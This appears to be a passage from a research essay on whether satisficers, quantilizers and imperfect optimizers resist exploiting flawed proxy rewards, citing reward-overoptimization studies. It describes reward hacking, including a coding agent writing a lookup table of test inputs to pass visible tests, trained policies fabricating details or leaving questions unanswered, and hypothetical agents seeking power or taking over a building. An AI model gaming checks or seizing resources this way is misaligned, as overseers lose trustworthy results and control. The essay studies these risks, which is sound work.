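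A game in *LatentGym* (2026) could be adapted to test this. The model sees 20 values one at a time and must accept or pass on each before seeing the next. It gets the full reward for accepting the highest value and partial credit for coming close. In one version, only the highest value exceeds a hidden threshold, which the model can learn over ten rounds. Satisficing with that threshold would again lead to the same choice as maximizing.

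Putting several values above the threshold would distinguish satisficing from maximizing. An experimenter could tell the model that 70 is good enough in some games and 80 in others, and check whether the value at which it stops changes accordingly. This would show whether the model can follow a standard it is given. To test whether the model has a standard of its own, the experimenter could leave out the instruction and add 20 to every value. An agent with a fixed aspiration level would then tend to stop sooner.

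## Does the shortfall limit how far a flawed objective is exploited?

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they give a policy a proxy objective instead. If the action that scores best on the proxy is bad in reality, a policy that misses that action may do better than one that finds it. It therefore matters whether the shortfall comes from a stable standard of "good enough" or from error that better engineering would remove.

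### Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a government ranks schools by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test until the scores are a poor measure of what the pupils know.

A shortfall doesn't always help when the proxy is flawed. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so a policy that falls short of the highest score only loses quality on average.

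A shortfall can help when the proxy works for ordinary actions and fails for unusual ones. Among the answers people typically write, longer ones may be better, so a proxy may learn to favor length. A policy that pushes the score far enough will then write answers that are much too long. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this kind to be the main reason true quality eventually falls. A policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately, but they thought their models couldn't do that.

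Suppose a policy can choose among 99 honest actions that each score 8 and one exploit, a harmful action that the proxy wrongly scores at 10. A maximizer always takes the exploit. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 accepts all 100 actions and takes the exploit 1% of the time. A noisy maximizer with T = 2.3 takes it about 2.4% of the time. In this example, noise protects against the exploit almost as well as an aspiration level does.

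If the exploit's score rises to 20, the satisficer still takes it 1% of the time, but the noisy maximizer takes it 65% of the time. Cutting the temperature to a tenth raises the noisy maximizer's rate to 98%, even if the exploit scores only 10. The satisficer's protection depends instead on honest actions outnumbering exploits among the actions that are good enough.

### A test with policy networks

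*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a policy gets better at optimizing. The policies controlled simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. A standard policy network takes in the body's state and, in one pass, outputs a bell curve over possible movements for each joint. The paper's alternative starts with rough curves and refines them over five passes. In each pass, the network also receives the current curves and the direction of change that would most increase the objective.

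Both kinds of policy had the same hidden layers and learned from the same kind of objective, estimated value plus an entropy bonus. The value estimates came from two additional networks that learned to predict future reward.

Marino and colleagues estimated the amortization gap at 100 states. For each state, they started from the policy's own output and adjusted the curve in 100 small steps to raise the objective. The total increase was the estimated gap. On average, the five-pass policies had smaller gaps in every environment where the researchers measured them. But each policy had its own value networks, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. The value estimates could also be wrong, so part of a measured gap may be value that doesn't exist.

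Narrowing the gap after training made little difference to the rewards the policies earned. Marino and colleagues gave the one-pass policies 50 extra optimization steps for every action and saw no noticeable improvement. Giving the five-pass policies five more passes shrank their estimated gap further, but generally didn't raise their reward and slightly lowered it on two tasks. They suggest that the extra optimization may exploit errors in the value estimates.

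Better optimization did help during training. The five-pass policies matched or beat the one-pass policies on every task, apparently in large part because they explored a wider range of promising actions. Trying an overrated action during training also produces data that can correct the overestimate, which doesn't happen when the extra optimization comes after training.

The five-pass policies also led to more overestimation during training, which the researchers measured by comparing the value estimates with the returns the policies earned. A stronger optimizer is better at finding actions whose value the networks have overrated, and those inflated values then enter the targets the networks learn from.

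The usual remedy is to take the lower of the two networks' estimates. This is the same as

$$\text{mean} - \beta \times \text{standard deviation}$$

with β = 1. If the two estimates are 10 and 14, their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 2, so the result is 10. Marino and colleagues raised β to 2.5, which would give 7, and this reduced the overestimation and made training more stable. On the hopper they used only 1.5, because 2.5 made the estimates too pessimistic. The one-pass policies kept the standard setting, since a higher penalty didn't help them.

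The one-pass policies' weaker optimization therefore gave some protection against a flawed objective, but five passes removed that protection. An aspiration level isn't needed to explain this. The flaw was also easier to correct than most, because the true reward kept arriving and showed where the estimates were wrong. If the reward itself is wrong, more data of the same kind won't reveal the error.

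### Training on a reward model or searching with it

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. Designers can amortize the optimization by using the reward model to train the policy with reinforcement learning. They can also optimize directly, without changing the policy. A simple way to do this is best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. If amortization limits exploitation, the trained policy should lose less true quality than best-of-n sampling does at the same proxy score.

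Gao and colleagues made this comparison with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, and treated its scores as true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n.

They fitted the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

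$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty on uncertain values. The trained policy over-optimizes more slowly as KL divergence grows, but it also improves more slowly, because many of the changes training makes to the policy affect neither score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

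The methods gave more similar results when compared at equal proxy scores. The trained policy at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, so it was over-optimizing more, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. Amortization therefore didn't make the policy consistently safer at the same proxy score. These runs are from 2022 and used models far weaker than current ones.

More recent work also finds the two methods similar in theory. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and compared best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the highest gold score grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large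 Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a variant of best-of-n whose KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the theoretical optimum.

Neither result involves training a policy, so neither can show what amortization error does. But the theory of Aouad and colleagues does give a limit on how much optimization a proxy can support. The useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and a policy that exceeds it risks over-optimization, while one that stays below it gives up real gains. To help, a shortfall would therefore have to match the quality of the proxy, and nothing ensures that amortization error does.

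Training can also find exploits that sampling doesn't. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling against the same reward models, with policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. One proxy came to reward heavy formatting, which accounted for 35% of this excess in one set of reinforcement learning runs but none of it with best-of-n.

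The exploits depended on what each proxy rewarded. When the researchers asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, policies trained on one proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on another proxy invented far less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. These results show that a one-pass policy can learn to exploit a proxy thoroughly. They don't establish that training exploits more at equal reward, because the two methods weren't matched by proxy score.

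*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In several settings, a more reliable check rejected a higher-than-average share of the answers whose proxy reward had risen most clearly during training.

Which reward model is better can even depend on the method. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one.

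### How long would the protection last?

A shortfall protects people only if it lasts through engineers' changes to improve the system. The table shows what one would expect from each kind of shortfall when the proxy stays the same.

| Cause of the shortfall | Larger network | Further training on the proxy | Search added around the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration level inside the policy | Stays | Wears away if higher scores still earn more | Mostly disappears |
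| Random approximation error | Shrinks with enough data | Shrinks | Mostly disappears |
| Entropy bonus or KL penalty | Stays | Stays while the designers keep the term | Mostly disappears |
| Consistent mistake | Shrinks if lack of capacity caused it | Shrinks if training exposes it | May stay if the search uses the same estimates |

The evidence on network size doesn't show that larger networks exploit a proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training, but the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes, the comparison could easily have missed a trend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models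 relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Theoretical work gives reason to expect trouble at much higher levels of capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. They argue that if the proxy reward is fixed and based on outcomes, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would do little harm, because it couldn't write a change that engineers would accept.

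Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. This supports the idea that a shortfall can protect against a flawed objective, but the limit has to be deliberate. Engineers try to remove approximation error, so any safety it provides is likely to disappear as they succeed.

Further training can gradually remove even a real aspiration level. If a satisficing policy chooses actions with proxy scores of 10 and 8 equally often, training on the proxy score still shifts it toward the 10. The aspiration level lasts only if the reward stops increasing above that level. In one run by Wang, Du and colleagues, the share of the proxy gain without a matching gold gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score leveled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold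 score fell slightly from its peak.

Search undoes an aspiration level even faster. If a program samples four actions from this satisficer and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns the action that scores 10 about 94% of the time. With the noisy maximizer at T = 2.3, the figure is about 98%. The aspiration level still has an effect after search only if it also applies to the final choice among the samples.

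In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge notes that many systems use a trained policy to give a planner a good starting point. He expects advanced AI to be mostly amortized, with some search. He argues that amortized systems are probably safer because their behavior tends to stay close to their training data, while a planner's behavior can depart from it without limit given enough computation. This argument seems most convincing for a policy that imitates safe examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own examples, and a flawed reward determines which ones training reinforces.

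More search doesn't always exploit a proxy more, partly because training may leave less to search through. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a case where best-of-n with a large n gave worse results after reinforcement learning than before. But *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports an earlier proof that best-of-n over-optimizes when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed.

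### Is a satisficer safe?

A stable aspiration level inside the final selection would last, but an exploit can also meet it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, a visible test might check joining two tables, and a hidden one might combine joining, grouping and filtering in a single query.

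Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, yet many failed the hidden ones. With each of three search methods, Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. A satisficer that stopped as soon as the visible tests passed would have accepted this program.

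Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, probably in part because weaker ones can't make the features work together. More search didn't eliminate the gap, and it often made the worst cases worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that reducing optimization pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised another objection, that a satisficer has no reason not to build a maximizer. Suppose an agent has to earn at least $1,000. Writing a program that earns as much money as possible, by any means, would probably meet this requirement. If such a program is easier to write than a careful one, the agent may well find it first.

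An agent might also use resources without limit to make success certain. Suppose it has to make 100 paperclips. After making them, it might recount them, build better sensors in case it had miscounted, and take over the building to protect them. An agent that maximizes its chance of success always gains a little from another precaution. A satisficer that needs only a 95% chance can stop, but it has no reason to reject a plan that includes taking over the building, because that plan also meets the 95% threshold.

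Designers could have the agent choose the cheapest acceptable plan. This rules out most wasteful plans, but the agent is then minimizing cost, and its measure of cost may also be flawed. If that measure leaves out damage to a river, for example, the cheapest plan might involve dumping waste there.

Some researchers argue that satisficers would tend to seek power. Suppose an agent can bring about ten outcomes, nine of which require first gaining control of more resources. If we shuffle the values of the outcomes at random, the satisficer is equally likely to pick each one, so it seeks control nine times in ten. The same holds for a maximizer, a noisy maximizer, and any other agent that chooses outcomes only by their value.

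The shuffling is the argument's weak point, because designers don't choose objectives at random and many would rule out some harmful outcomes from the start. The argument also concerns agents that choose among outcomes and know how to reach them. A random sequence of actions rarely leads to power, and a policy that imitates ordinary behavior favors familiar outcomes whatever their value. The objection is therefore weaker for a one-pass network than for a planner. Armstrong's objection likewise requires an agent that can plan and carry out a project such as writing another program.

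### Quantilizers

All these objections concern a satisficer that treats every acceptable plan alike, however strange. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes the quantilizer, which stays close to ordinary behavior. It starts from a base distribution, p<sub>0</sub>, such as the actions people would take in the same situation, and samples from the fraction q that scores highest on the proxy. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of those actions.

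Because the best fraction has a total probability of q, restricting the choice to it multiplies each remaining action's probability by 1/q. No action can become more likely than that, so for any kind of harm,

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{\text{expected harm under } p_0}{q}$$

Suppose people would take a disastrous action once in a million choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it at most once in 100,000, even if the proxy ranks it first, in which case a maximizer would take it every time. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which action is disastrous. Taylor also showed that if all they know about the harm is how often ordinary behavior causes it, no other rule achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

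Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so each answer becomes at most n times as likely as before. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 samples, best-of-10 returns it at most 0.1% of the time. With n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, the exploit would be among the samples more than 99% of the time and would be returned if it had the highest score.

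A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.5 nats. If an answer has a base probability of one in a thousand, best-of-256 returns it at most about 26% of the time. A trained policy with the same KL divergence could return it about 74% of the time, because a KL limit constrains only an average over all answers.

A quantilizer gives up some capability for safety. It can't do much better than the best of what people already do, so it would be of little use for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The base distribution also has to be safe. If one in ten of the people it copies would cut corners to raise the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might always cut corners.

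The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If harm requires three particular actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each separately with q = 0.1, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary behavior. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the agent then needs a base distribution over plans. A one-pass network could learn to imitate a quantilizer, but the guarantee would no longer hold if its designers later trained it to raise the proxy score.
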